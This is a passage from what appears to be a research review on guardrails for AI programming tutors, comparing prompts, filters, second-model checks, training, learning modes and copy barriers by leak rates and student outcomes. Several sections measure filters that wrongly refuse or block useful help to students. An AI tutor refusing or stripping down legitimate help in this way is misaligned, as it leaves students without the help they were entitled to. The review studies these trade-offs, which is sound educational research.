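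The strictest filter replaced 581 of the 599 replies, including 400 that the majority had not flagged, and the average helpfulness score fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. A looser filter let 11 flagged replies through but still replaced 503. When Kadir added a second model to read the replies for meaning, it blocked only two more and brought no reliable improvement.

A second model does better as part of a larger process. In *EduGuard*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested programming tutors on 600 questions written by instructors and teaching assistants. On the questions where course rules restricted help, tutors with only a carefully written prompt leaked 23% to 25% of the time. A tutor that could also search the course materials and then checked its own replies leaked 18% of the time. EduGuard, which uses separate components to choose the type of help and check the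 reply, leaked 10% of the time.

The largest part of that gain came from a step before the model writes its answer, in which EduGuard decides whether a question calls for an explanation, a hint, help in locating a bug, the correction of a misconception or a refusal with guidance. Removing this step raised the leak rate from 10% to 27%, whereas removing the separate checking model raised it only to 13%. Giving a tutor the course materials did not prevent leaks. A basic version that searched them leaked on 31% of the restricted questions, and in one example it copied nearly complete code from the lab instructions.

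EduGuard's checking model mainly tests whether the course materials support each claim in a reply. When EduGuard allowed 10% of claims to be unsupported, it wrongly refused or redrafted 19% of acceptable replies. Allowing 30% cut this to 5%, but let more false statements through.

The remaining method is to train a model to tutor. Developers show it pairs of replies and reward the better teaching, or reward replies that are likely to lead the student to a correct next step. Google trained LearnLM, a version of its Gemini models, this way. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in which secondary pupils in the UK got either pre-written mathematics hints or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM supervised by a person. Because of this supervision, the trial cannot show how reliably LearnLM would withhold answers on its own.

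Kadir notes that Google has built LearnLM's abilities into Gemini since version 2.5. With a tutoring prompt and no filter, Gemini 2.5 gave 19 flagged replies out of 599. Gemini 3.5, the unfiltered model in the main test, was slightly more helpful but gave 181 flagged replies with a different prompt. Since Gemini 3.5 is newer and presumably had the same training, the prompt may explain much of the difference.

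| Method | Added delay | Money | Help wrongly blocked | Leaks in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None that students would notice | Almost none | Depends on the wording | 23–25% of restricted questions (Hossain and colleagues); 14.5% of last replies (Tompkins and colleagues) |
| Rule-based filter | Very little | Little to run, but staff must write and test the rules | 400 unflagged replies out of 599, at the strictest setting (Kadir) | None flagged by a majority of judges |
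| Second-model check, within a larger process | At least one more model call | At least one more call per reply | 5–19%, counting redrafts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10% of restricted questions |
| Training | None | High, but paid once by the developer | Depends on the training examples | 3% of replies, with a different prompt (Kadir) |

The last column gives only a rough comparison because the tests used different questions and definitions of a leak.

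Model calls cost little. In June 2023, CodeHelp's whole process cost about $0.002 per question, and Liffiton and colleagues estimated that a semester of unrestricted use by 50 students would cost less than $10. GPT-4 would have cost about 25 times as much, or up to $250 for the same class. Staff time to write and test the rules probably costs more.

Delay is a bigger problem. CodeAid's students complained about slow replies until the team streamed each reply as the model wrote it. Streaming is impossible with a filter that has to read the whole reply before the student sees it. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), a report on a tutor that gives hints in an introductory programming course, also lists responsiveness among the areas that need more work.

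### Guardrails in the editor and on local computers

CodeHelp runs on a web page, so students have to leave their code to use it. Sapoglu and Mohamed (2026), in *Learning, Not Just Coding*, instead put the guardrail inside the code editor with VibeLearner, an extension for Visual Studio Code. The extension sends the model the open file and any code the student has selected, but not the rest of the project.

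VibeLearner's three modes ask guiding questions, give limited hints, or explain step by step with small examples. The extension adds the chosen mode's rules to every request, so the mode applies for the whole conversation. However, these rules are only instructions to the model, and no separate filter checks its replies.

Sapoglu and Mohamed tested VibeLearner without student participants, using ten messages that covered five common beginners' mistakes, each worded once as a novice would put it and once as a more experienced student would. Given the message "My loop is crashing at the end. Fix the code for me," an ordinary assistant on the same model returned a corrected loop, while VibeLearner asked the sender to work out the value of `i` on the last pass. The one expert who rated the replies judged that VibeLearner withheld the solution every time. But ten messages are too few to show that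 a guardrail is reliable. An assistant that gave away the solution in 15% of its replies would still get through ten without doing so about one time in five.

VibeLearner can also use an open-weight model, which a university can download and run on its own computers. Students' messages then stay in-house, and the university decides when to change the model. This control matters for guardrails because a prompt that works with one version may fail with the next.

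Tran-Le and colleagues built LeetCoach, a practice platform for data structures, on the open-weight model Gemma 3 and published the whole prompt. The prompt forbids complete functions and main logic, even if the student asks for them. It allows small examples of Python syntax unrelated to the problem, so a student can ask how a chained comparison works without being given the one the solution needs. A separate button turns the student's own pseudocode into Python, because the designers wanted students to practise reasoning more than syntax. In a pilot with 19 students, novices did much better on an unassisted problem after using LeetCoach than on one before. The pilot had no comparison group, so practice alone may explain the gain.

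Open-weight models don't seem to leak much more than commercial ones of similar size. In the EduGuard tests, the open-weight Llama 3.1 leaked on 25% of restricted questions and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 23%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main extra burden of open-weight models is that the university has to supply and maintain the computers.

### How many students see a leak

A low leak rate per reply can still affect many students. In the Florida trial, the 132 students who worked on `bar` and two other short exercises sent 2,467 messages, or between 18 and 19 each on average. Suppose that an assistant leaks in 2% of its replies, a hypothetical rate close to what Kazemitabaar's team found in CodeAid. If each reply leaks independently of the others, a student has a 0.98¹⁸, or about 0.70, chance of getting 18 replies without a leak. Around 30% of students, or about 40 of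 the 132, would therefore see at least one leak.

The number of messages matters as much as the leak rate. Eastwood and colleagues found that students whose Socratic assistant could not see their code sent about 33 messages over the three exercises, while those with a direct assistant that could see it sent about 12. At a 2% leak rate, 49% of the first group and 22% of the second would see at least one leak. Over a semester with 100 replies per student, 87% would. To keep that share at 5% over 18 replies, the assistant could leak in only about one reply in 350.

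In practice, leaks are not independent. In the cybersecurity course, the tutor's last reply gave the solution in 5 of the 11 sampled conversations where the student's final message asked for one outright, but in only 3 of the 47 where the student wanted to understand something. Students also differ in how often they ask for solutions. Suppose one student in ten asks often and gets a leak in 20% of replies, while the other nine never get one. The average is still 2%, but now only about 10% of students see a leak. Those students see three or four each, and they are the ones doing the least of the work themselves.

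Leaks can also cluster by exercise. If the assistant leaks in 6% of replies about `bar` and never on the other two exercises, about 31% of students still see a leak, but they all see the solution to the same exercise. The teacher can then learn little from the marks for `bar` about who can find a boundary error. The overall leak rate would not show this problem, but the designer can easily fix it by writing a stricter rule for that exercise alone.

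### Replies too guarded to help

Stricter rules also withhold more of what students need. A filter for `bar` might block any reply containing the numbers 0 and 10, since both appear in the solution. It would then also block the explanation that a list of 10 rows starts at row 0, which a student who doesn't understand the crash needs to learn.

Wrong refusals can affect more students than leaks do. If one in ten of an assistant's replies is a wrong refusal, 85% of students will get at least one in 18 replies, by the same calculation as before. Students may not realize that a leak is an error, but they notice a useless answer at once and may switch to another chatbot, as some did in the Florida trial.

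What the assistant does after blocking a reply therefore matters as much as how often it blocks one. Kadir's filter replaced blocked replies with a stock reply, which cannot refer to the student's code. EduGuard gives the model the checker's feedback and has it try once more, and falls back on a refusal with guidance if that also fails. For `bar`, the assistant could replace a blocked reply containing the finished test with a prediction question about cell (0, 9), so the student still has something to do. Requiring at least Pisan's minimum level of help, a description of the approach in words, would also prevent the emptiest replies.

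### ChatGPT in the next tab

Guardrails cannot control what students do outside the assistant, and many students who used CodeAid also used ChatGPT. VibeLearner runs in the same editor as commercial code completion tools, so a student who leaves one on can get the corrected loop in grey text while VibeLearner is asking about the value of `i`.

This limits how far a designer should go to prevent leaks. A leak gives a student one solution, but a student who gives up on the course assistant can get all of them elsewhere, and the teacher no longer sees that student's questions. Reducing leaks from 2% to nearly zero isn't worthwhile if the extra refusals drive even a few more students away.

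Several of the teachers Kazemitabaar interviewed wanted to give students more reasons to keep using CodeAid. Two suggested adding a complete editor where students could run their code. Another worried that switching off a feature would send students to ChatGPT. Students preferred ChatGPT partly because it accepted longer inputs and had a single box for any kind of question. Some avoided CodeAid because it made them rate every reply before they could ask again. A designer could fix all of these problems without giving away any more code.

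Guardrails work best for students who want them. Some of CodeAid's students told the researchers they never tried to get a solution out of it, and one avoided the repair feature altogether to learn more. It does these students little harm if the assistant occasionally reveals a solution. Students who only want to finish the exercise can get solutions elsewhere, so a course needs to give them some other reason to do the work, such as an unassisted test that counts towards the grade.

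## Deciding who controls the help

Because students can always turn to another chatbot, designers also have to settle who may change the guardrail and the rest of the help. They have three decisions to assign: how much help the student gets, what kind it is (a hint, an example, a test to run) and when it comes. The student, the teacher or the system can make each decision alone, or they can share it.

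### Dividing up the decisions

| Who decides | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Knows what they have tried and what confuses them | May choose the full solution on the night of the deadline, or not realise that anything is wrong |
| Teacher | Knows what the exercise is for and what the exam will test | Sets one rule for the whole class, often days before anyone gets stuck |
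| System | Has the student's code and errors at the moment of need | Has to guess what the student understands |
| Shared | Lets one party correct another's mistakes | Gives beginners more to decide, and confuses them if nobody has made clear who has the last word |

What kind of help to give is the easiest decision to leave largely to the student. In *Learner and Instructor Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, Wu, Tang and Ericson (2025) gave 15 novice programmers Python exercises and a help button they could press at any time. The novices pressed it because they had a specific question, their own attempt had failed, or they didn't know how to begin. The researchers then showed ten instructors screenshots of the code at those moments, and all ten said they would need to hear from the student to choose suitable help.

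Two students with the same untouched `bar` on the screen can need different help. One may never have seen an index error, while the other knows the term but can't tell which loop causes it. Wu and colleagues suggest that students highlight the confusing line or pick a description of their problem from a short list, which takes a few seconds and means the system doesn't have to infer the problem.

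It is harder to decide who should control the level of help, because what a student wants depends on the occasion. One of the ten instructors expected students to seek the quickest route to a full solution on homework but to use more demanding kinds of help when revising for an exam. A designer could therefore set a strict limit for an assigned exercise and let students choose freely when they practise the same material later. Students mostly want to decide for themselves, with the system making suggestions, while most of the instructors preferred the system to decide, with the student able to veto. These are stated preferences, as are the other survey figures on control.

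*Policy-Governed LLM Routing with Intent Matching for Instrument Laboratories* (2026) notes that current AI tutors usually give instructors little control over when a student may get more help. It describes a gateway, software that sits between the students and the model and applies the instructor's rules to each message. Its developers used simulated messages to test whether the gateway follows those rules, so the tests did not measure learning.

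### A button that lifts the guardrail

A course can also let students switch the guardrail off. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, tried this in one weekly lab of a large introductory course. Students worked in C with a chat assistant that explained concepts and syntax but was instructed not to give code. Once they had started a chat, they could press a "See Solution" button, which asked the same model for a complete solution with an explanation. The lecturers told students they were welcome to use the button, and they lost no marks for doing so.

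The lab had three exercises: write a function that tests whether a number is prime, repair one that looks for repeated values, and repair a C counterpart of `bar` with the same missing check. Of the 885 students, 440 pressed the button at least once, and 14% pressed it for all three exercises. About as many used it for the prime function (39%) as for the counterpart of `bar` (38%). Only 17% used it for the repeated values, where the repair just changes the starting point of one loop.

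Afterwards, 839 students explained their choice. Those who had pressed the button mostly said they were stuck or wanted to check their own answer. Others were short of time or curious about what the model would write. One explained, "I wasn't sure how to do 'boundary checks' on indexed elements", and added that they had not needed the button for the other exercises. A complete example of a different function, such as the one-dimensional `near`, might have helped that student just as much. Other students who pressed it admitted to a lack of self-control, and one wrote "don't give us the option to be lazy". Most of those who did not press the button thought they would learn more by solving the problem themselves. Some felt that pressing it would be cheating, even though the course allowed it.

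The logs only partly support the explanation about time. About half of the students who started on the last day pressed the button, roughly the same share as on every other day except the first, when 35% did. But the students with the lowest exam marks did much of their work late. Students in the bottom quarter made 52% of their solution requests on the last day, compared with 8% for the top quarter.

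Students who never used the button averaged 73 in the course's supervised exams. Those who used it for one or two exercises averaged 72 and 73 respectively, and those who used it for every exercise averaged 66. The figures don't show that the button did any harm, because they come from a single lab and weaker students have more reason to ask for solutions.

The lab's design probably also made the button more attractive than it would be elsewhere. The solution request included the exercise text, but the guarded chat did not, so pressing the button was the easiest way to get a reply that took the task into account. For the prime function, the instructions told students to ask the chatbot for the code, which it had to refuse. The three exercises together were worth only 0.1% of the course mark.

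Even so, the button has an advantage over a guardrail that students can only get around by leaving the assistant. The request stays in the log, so a teacher can offer help to a student who asks for the solution every time. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using the pattern of requests over a whole term to find students at risk. They also suggest that an assistant might release a solution only after a student has been stuck for a long time.

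### On or off by default

In that lab the guardrail stayed on until a student acted, whereas students using commercial chatbots have to find a study mode and switch it on. The difference matters because people often keep the default setting.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relying on LLMs*, interviewed 16 computer science students about their own chat logs and then showed the students' practices to six instructors. Five of the instructors wanted guardrails on by default, reasoning that students would otherwise opt out. The researchers recommend such a default, along with game-like and sympathetic replies so that students don't abandon the tool. They don't recommend the same strictness for every use, because students and instructors broadly agreed on some uses, such as looking up information or correcting a finished quiz, and clearly disagreed about having the model write an essay or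 solve a programming quiz. Six instructors are too few to represent the profession, and the study did not measure how such a default affects learning.

A small step can put off many students. *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (2025) describes an online data science course at the University of Michigan in which students had to click an activation button and agree to anonymous recording before they could get hints. Only 34 of the 74 students did so. The consent form may have deterred some of the others, but these students were being offered help, and one would expect fewer to opt in to a restriction.

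What students want also changes from week to week. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), an analysis of conversations from several teaching tools, found that students moved from exploring a subject towards extracting answers at assessment time. It also found that students treated scaffolding as an obstacle to the answer. If students can change the scaffolding setting at any time, they will therefore tend to weaken it most in the week before a deadline.

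One way to respect both wishes is to let students choose in advance. At the start of the unit on indices, each student could decide whether to have a solution button on the last day, and that choice would then be locked in. The student who asked not to have the option to be lazy could give up the button without removing it for anyone else. None of these studies tested such a lock, and some students would surely regret their choice, so a teacher would need to be able to change it.

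### Learning modes in commercial tools

The learning mode that matters most for programming is in Anthropic's Claude Code, since a coding agent can otherwise do an entire exercise. In the Learning output style, the agent writes routine code itself and stops when it reaches a real design decision, such as how to handle errors or which data structure to use. It leaves a few lines empty, marks the place in the file with the comment `TODO(human)`, and tells the user what is already there, what to write and what to consider. It waits until the user says the lines are ready, then comments on them once and carries on.

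This division of work suits some courses much better than others. If asked to repair `bar`, the agent could well treat the boundary test as routine and write it, leaving the student to decide what a blur should do at the edge of an image. That is roughly what a later course on image processing needs, but a unit on indices needs nearly the opposite. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* quotes Drew Bent, the company's education lead, who hopes that the tool will let any programmer become a "really good engineering manager", but a first-year student has to learn to write the loops first.

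Teachers can change how the work is divided by writing their own style, a text file that could tell the agent to leave every test on an index to the student. They can put the file in the project folder they hand out and select the style in the project's settings. The name in the settings file has to match exactly, so writing `learning` for the built-in `Learning` style gives the agent's default behaviour. Students can undo the teacher's choice with one command, which takes effect from their next message. The style also doesn't apply to most subagents, the helper agents to which Claude Code can pass parts of a job, so they may return code that leaves nothing for the student to write.

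The large chatbots offer something similar for conversation. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks questions and gives hints instead of the full answer, and Gemini's Guided Learning, which explains a concept gradually and checks understanding with short prompts. Claude's chat also has a learning mode, which Anthropic released first to universities and then to all users. Bent told Engadget that the idea came from students who knew that copying from a chatbot did them no good in the long run.

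*TeachLM* (2025) reports an informal trial of all three modes, with dozens of conversations on different learning scenarios. The testers found the teaching rudimentary. The chatbots tended to miss what the student already knew, fall back on multiple-choice questions and write too much, and they still gave answers away. The testers were developing their own tutoring model, and the chatbots have had several new versions since, so the verdict may no longer hold.

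The larger weakness is probably that students can leave the mode. Lin and colleagues consider the real effect of Study Mode uncertain because students often return to the ordinary mode. Trials that put a mode into lessons avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes describe one in Sierra Leone, where 48 mathematics classes either used Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or had their usual teaching. Results from such trials apply to schools where the teacher brings the mode into the lesson, and can't show how many students would choose it at home.

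### Help that arrives unasked

Buttons and modes both rely on the student to ask for help at some point. A student whose `bar` returns 24 at the top edge sees no error, so has no reason to ask. Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, cite research showing that the learners who most need help are often the least able to notice that they need it. Proactive help, which comes without a request, could reach these learners.

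Most students have already met AI help as inline completion. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a study by developers of the JetBrains code editors, reports that users accept only about 30% of the completions they see, which suggests the editor could hold back many of the rest. It also describes two habits that James Prather's research group observed mainly among novices. In shepherding, the novice slowly accepts one suggestion after another. In drifting, the suggestions don't match what the novice meant, and the novice goes in circles debugging the result. Either could happen to a student repairing `bar`.

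#### What proactive suggestions do for programmers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, built a chat assistant that looks at the programmer's code and offers suggestions without being asked. After the programmer has been idle for five seconds, it shows up to three one-line summaries, which can open into code and an explanation, and then waits at least 20 seconds before offering more. If a program fails, it responds immediately. In the study, 65 students, most with intermediate or advanced Python, worked in two 20-minute sessions, one with a version of this assistant and one with an ordinary chat.

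All versions of the proactive assistant raised the share of tests that the students' programs passed, by 12% to 18%. With the basic version, 90% of students preferred the assistant to the ordinary chat, and with a version that could also preview its changes in the code, 80% did. A third version offered five suggestions at a time and waited only five seconds between offers. It raised productivity by about as much as the others, but only 47% preferred it, and many found it distracting. Several students wanted to switch the suggestions on and off themselves.

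The ordinary chat could not see the code, so part of the advantage may have come from access to the code rather than from the unasked suggestions. The study measured only performance. One participant worried that relying on constant suggestions could keep them from understanding the code.

Timing also mattered in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study. Developers understood unrequested suggestions faster than replies they had asked for, but they generally rejected suggestions that came just after they had turned down an edit by the AI. An assistant for learners should treat a deleted completion as a refusal and wait before suggesting more.

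#### What they do for learning

There is much less evidence about learning. Kotalwar and colleagues had 117 adults solve calculus problems on paper with an AI tutor. One group's tutor saw only their messages. The second group's tutor also saw their written work through a phone camera whenever they asked something. The third group's tutor could also watch between questions and step in. This proactive tutor pointed out more errors and gave more directive hints, and its users found this supportive. About a third of them wanted this help more often.

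All three groups improved on a test without help, and the researchers could not detect a difference between them. With around 40 people in each group, they could have missed a modest difference. An exploratory analysis gave tentative evidence that proactive help may benefit people who knew little beforehand. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles Based on Student Needs* (2026) compared human tutors who approached students with tutors who waited to be asked, and found a similarly tentative pattern. Neither approach was significantly better for students near the middle of the range. The estimated benefit of being approached was larger for students further below the middle, but this trend was not statistically significant either.

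For `bar`, a proactive assistant should do almost the opposite of the one Chen and colleagues tested. It should stay quiet when the program crashes and suggest a cell to try when the code runs but the sum is wrong. The student can still decide what happens next. In *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), a study in which school pupils helped design a programming tutor, one participant said the tutor had asked whether they wanted a hint or preferred to do the problem alone, "which was a nice option".

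### Barriers to copying code

A designer can also let students have the code but make it harder to use without thinking. *Do Not Copy/Paste* (Olatunji, Klein and Djire, 2026) lists ways to manage what it calls the handoff, when generated code moves from the chat into the student's file. The assistant can explain before it shows code. It can release the code only after the student has summarised it, confirmed it or written a test, or it can attach a record of where the code came from. Sankaranarayanan's button, which stayed locked until the student had explained the code, is a similar method and has the best evidence, since most of the students who had to explain their code could later repair it alone.

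Olatunji and colleagues tried a simpler method, which they call a soft barrier. They instructed the model to put unusual characters, such as ones that take up no space on the screen, into the names in its code. The code looks normal, but Python usually rejects it when someone pastes it into an editor. For `bar`, the student would get an error on a line that looks correct and would have to retype it.

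The barrier is unreliable. Invisible characters broke 85% of GPT-5.2's correct solutions to one set of exercises, but fewer than 1% of its solutions to another. Eighteen people then did two short Python tasks, some with the barrier and some without. Those with it reported editing the code much more than those without it, nearly all of whom pasted it. They needed three to five attempts per task, compared with one or two in the other group. They also felt that they understood the code better, but the researchers did not test this.

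Some of the editing could have been a search for the invisible character, which teaches nothing about indices. A student can also get round the barrier by asking the model for clean code. Olatunji and colleagues acknowledge this and oppose hiding such a barrier from users because that would be deceptive. They also warn that the characters can interfere with screen readers, which read text aloud to blind users. A button that requires a test of the corner cells before it inserts the code would direct the extra effort to a skill the exercise is meant to practise, and the student would know the reason for it.

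### When protecting agency takes decisions away

Fan and colleagues found a paradox in workshop participants' experience of ChatWise, the add-on that comments on prompts to ChatGPT. An assistant that prompts reflection to protect learners' agency also determines when they should reflect, on what, and which requests are improper. The researchers break this paradox into four tensions and derive five criteria for a better design.

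| Tension | What happened in the workshop | What a better design would do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance against reflection | ChatWise advised a student to break a problem into steps, then objected that the step-by-step requests were too direct | Take the earlier conversation into account, and let the learner dispute the advice |
| Immediate intervention against room for self-regulation | Advice came when ChatGPT had already supplied a solution, and some students had lost interest in reflecting | Let the learner choose when to reflect, and keep earlier advice available |
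| Visibility against competition for attention | Advice covered the prompt box or the reply, or disappeared before the student could read it | Start with a small sign at the edge of the screen that the learner can expand |
| Adaptation by the system against control by the user | Experienced programmers got advice meant for beginners | Show the learner what the system assumes about them, and let them correct it |

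The second row combines two of the five criteria, those on timing and on keeping advice. All five come from the problems participants described and the designs they sketched. Nobody has yet built and tested an assistant that meets them. The participants knew a good deal about AI and interface design, which helped them criticise ChatWise but makes them unlike first-year students.

In the chat logs, students' next prompts tended to fit the advice when they were clarifying a task or describing what they had already considered, and to bypass it when they wanted complete code or a change of wording. Bypassing it does no harm when a student only wants different wording. But the add-on is meant for students who ask for the whole of `bar`, and they can ignore it.

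Ten of the participants' 17 storyboards moved the advice to before a prompt is sent, when no solution is on the screen yet. Fan and colleagues like the idea but would keep it optional, so that learners can go ahead, postpone the advice or come back to it. Sankaranarayanan's locked button is evidence for compulsion, because students could not dismiss its request for an explanation. Students may have to give up some control while they learn so that they can work alone afterwards.

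A sensible compromise is to make a check compulsory only at the steps the course reserves for students, and to tell them which steps those are. In the unit on indices, a student would have to predict the result for cell (0, 9) before getting any code for the boundary test. Everything else the assistant suggests would be optional, and a student who had already made the prediction in an earlier message could say so and move on. This exemption is important because much of the annoyance with ChatWise came from students who had already done the thinking.

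### The skill that control requires

Control over the help is of little use to students who can't judge what help they need. *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides asking for help into five stages: noticing that you need it, deciding to ask, choosing whom to ask, putting the request into words and judging the reply. Novices have trouble at every stage. In one study the paper cites, students gave ChatGPT the whole task without any effort of their own in a third of cases.

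Their remedy is to teach students to write a request with six parts: the AI's role, the learner's level, the context of the problem, the particular difficulty, what the AI should not provide and how it should teach. For `bar`, a student might write: "Act as a tutor. I'm in my first programming course and have just learned about lists. This function should add up the cells around a position, but it crashes at (8, 5), and I can't see which loop causes it. Don't write the code. Ask me to predict a value, then respond to my answer." By writing "Don't write the code", the student adds a guardrail to an ordinary chatbot that has none.

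#### A trial of brief instruction

In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much instruction students need to write such requests. They randomly assigned the students in an introductory course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to one of four short lessons. In each test, students read about a classmate with a programming problem and wrote a prompt meant to help the classmate learn. Markers scored each prompt for the six parts. At the start of the term, students averaged about 24% of the maximum score.

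| Lesson | Median time | Gain straight afterwards | Gain about six weeks later | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences advising students to use AI as a tutor | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points | 67% |
| Comics with example prompts | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points | 71% |
| Building a prompt by choosing each part from three options | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points | 69% |
| Choosing each part, then writing it, with automatic feedback | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points | 71% |

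Reading three comics therefore achieved most of the immediate gain in a tenth of the time the longest lesson took. Students who took the longest lesson still scored highest on a later test, a single question answered on paper during the final exam. But every group's scores had dropped by then, and even the best group averaged less than half marks.

Every group in the trial received a lesson. Students took the first test in week 1 and the lesson in week 8, so some of the gain could be ordinary progress during the course. The 8-point gain after the two-sentence reminder is therefore hard to interpret, but the differences between the groups are much firmer evidence. Only 431 of the 1,024 students completed every stage, but similar shares dropped out of each group.

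Exam results did not differ significantly between the groups. The data rule out large differences between the lessons but not small ones, and the trial can't show whether any lesson is better than none. The prompt scores measure only whether a prompt contains the six parts, not what the chatbot replied or whether the student worked through the reply.

#### What students can leave to the assistant

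Even before the lesson, students usually described the problem and their difficulty in their prompts, but almost nobody stated their own level, gave the AI a role or told it what to withhold. The lessons taught them to do this, but much of the improvement faded. Scores for setting the AI's role rose by 48 points after the comics, but by the end of term they were only 5 points above the starting level. A course assistant can include its role and what to withhold in its system prompt, so students don't need to remember them. Students still have to describe their difficulty, which only they know, but they already do that reasonably well.

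Habits that take more effort are harder to teach. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students who received rules for learning with a chatbot had about 17 messages per session, compared with 11 for students who could use it as they liked, and they asked for more step-by-step hints. But only 26% of their records showed active learning, compared with 11% in the other group, and that difference could be due to chance. The students also only partly adopted the habit of checking the chatbot's answers.

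This kind of training helps students who already have a question choose a helper and word their request, but it doesn't teach them to notice when they need help. A student who has fixed only the crash in `bar` could write an excellent prompt but sees nothing to ask about. To find the remaining fault, that student needs the habit of testing the corner cells and comparing the result with a sum worked out by hand.

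## Explaining suggestions and showing how far to trust them

A student who tests the corner cells of `bar` may find a wrong sum but not know what causes it. An assistant can explain the cause, but the student has to understand the explanation and decide whether to believe it. The student may also wonder why the assistant won't show the code, and whether the lecturer will read the question.

### Where the explanation goes

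General-purpose chatbots usually put the explanation after the code, so students can paste the repaired line without reading the explanation.

A second option is to put a short note beside each piece of code. *Ivie* (2024) describes a code editor extension that adds these notes as soon as the assistant has generated code, explaining anything from one variable to a whole block. In a lab study, programmers understood generated code better with the notes than with an existing tool for explaining code, and did not find the notes distracting.

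In *Experiences from Using Code Explanations Generated by Large Language Models* (2022), students using an online web development textbook could request several kinds of code explanation. They requested line-by-line explanations far more often than any other kind, perhaps because of the page's layout, but rated them less helpful than summaries.

The faults in `bar` suggest one reason. A note beside `total += values[i][j]` would explain that the line adds the cell in row `i` and column `j`. That explanation is correct whether or not the function works. To see the fault, a student has to connect this line with `range(row - 2, row + 3)` several lines above, and a note on either line alone won't show how they are connected.

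The assistant can also explain the idea before it shows any code. Students then have a reason to read the explanation carefully, because they still need the code. Explaining first takes extra time, and the effort is partly wasted if the code turns out to be wrong.

### Reading a reason and finding one

Suppose the assistant explains the repair like this:

> The test `0 <= i < 10` checks that row `i` exists. The lower limit matters because Python counts negative indices from the end of a list. Without it, the function would add cells from the bottom of the grid.

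The explanation is short and correct, and a student will probably agree with all of it. Agreeing feels like understanding, but it only takes recognising that a step makes sense once somebody else has written it down. In an unassisted test the student has to think of the step, and reading gives no sign of whether they could. The assistant could teach the same point actively:

> Here is the repaired function. On a grid of ones, what does it return for cell (1, 5), and what did the old version return? Write down both numbers, then run both versions. Explain any difference in one sentence.

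The new version returns 19 and the old one returns 24, because the old loop also adds five cells from row 9. A student who expected the old version to crash learns immediately that they misunderstood something. The student can check both numbers by running the code, so the assistant only has to judge the final sentence.

Psychologists call this self-explanation, in which learners explain something to themselves while they solve a problem or study an example. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) reviews the research and finds strong evidence, with some caveats, that prompting learners to do this improves learning. Successful learners tend to explain things well to themselves without prompting, but many others don't. The paper proposes using software to generate questions about the student's own program. For the original `bar`, a question could be which values `i`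 takes when `row` is 0. Software can find the answer by running the code, so a mistake in the assistant's reasoning can't lead it to mark a right answer wrong.

### Making students act on generated code

In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues built seven techniques that make students do something with generated code before they can use it. The table shows what each might require for `bar`.

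| Technique | What the student does | Example for `bar` |
|---|---|---|
| Guided-Write-Over | Types over each line while reading notes on it | Types `0 <= i < 10` |
| Solve-Code-Puzzle | Puts scrambled lines in order | Places the `if` inside both loops |
| Verify-and-Review | Finds errors that the AI has planted | Notices a loop that ends at `row + 2` |
| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | Turns an outline into code | Writes a test for "on the grid" |
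| Explain-before-Usage | Answers questions about code on the screen | Explains what `0 <=` is for |
| Lead-and-Reveal | Works out each step, then sees its line of code | Decides what to check before adding a cell |
| Trace-and-Predict | Steps through the code and predicts values | Predicts `total` after the first row |

In the first study, 82 students from a data structures course took a short test and then joined one of eight groups of ten or eleven. One group got code with an ordinary explanation, and each of the others used one technique. All the students completed four tasks with AI and then wrote two similar programs without AI in the same session.

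The group with the ordinary explanation averaged about 32 out of 100 on the unassisted programs, compared with 58 for Lead-and-Reveal students and 54 for those who solved code puzzles or traced values. None of these differences was statistically significant, because the groups were small and scores varied widely within them. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 153 students to detect an effect of this size reliably.

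Some techniques mainly annoyed people. One student called typing over the code "extremely annoying", and six of the eleven who looked for planted errors found them confusing. The puzzle sometimes accepted only one order for lines that could go in either order. Lead-and-Reveal averaged about 15 minutes, compared with 10 for the ordinary explanation.

The researchers then improved Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict and tested them on 42 students. Each student used both techniques and an ordinary explanation, on different topics and in varying order. After a break, they filled in missing lines in six programs without AI help. This time scores were highest after Trace-and-Predict (64 out of 100), followed by the ordinary explanation (58) and Lead-and-Reveal (55), but the differences were again not significant. Students needed about 8 minutes with the ordinary explanation, 14 with Lead-and-Reveal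 and 21 with Trace-and-Predict, which they also found the most demanding.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues nevertheless recommend Lead-and-Reveal, mainly because students' confidence matched their later scores better with it (a correlation of 0.26) than with the ordinary explanation (0.16). Both correlations are weak, and 42 students are too few to show that they differ. The technique that did best in the first study came last in the second, so the evidence for it is weak. The reversal may have happened because students who had just answered a series of questions read the next ordinary explanation more actively. The ordinary explanation had also improved, with a note on every line.

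Sankaranarayanan's locked button had a clearer effect, perhaps because the students explained a program they were building and later had to fix. Kazemitabaar's students had to apply an idea to a new program, which is harder.

For `bar`, this suggests asking one or two questions about the boundary and none about the lines that initialise `total` or skip the centre. Students in both studies complained about questions on obvious code, and each question takes time. As with CodeAid's hidden repairs, the assistant should test its code before asking about it, so that students don't spend ten minutes working out the reasons for a faulty program.

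### Better presentation

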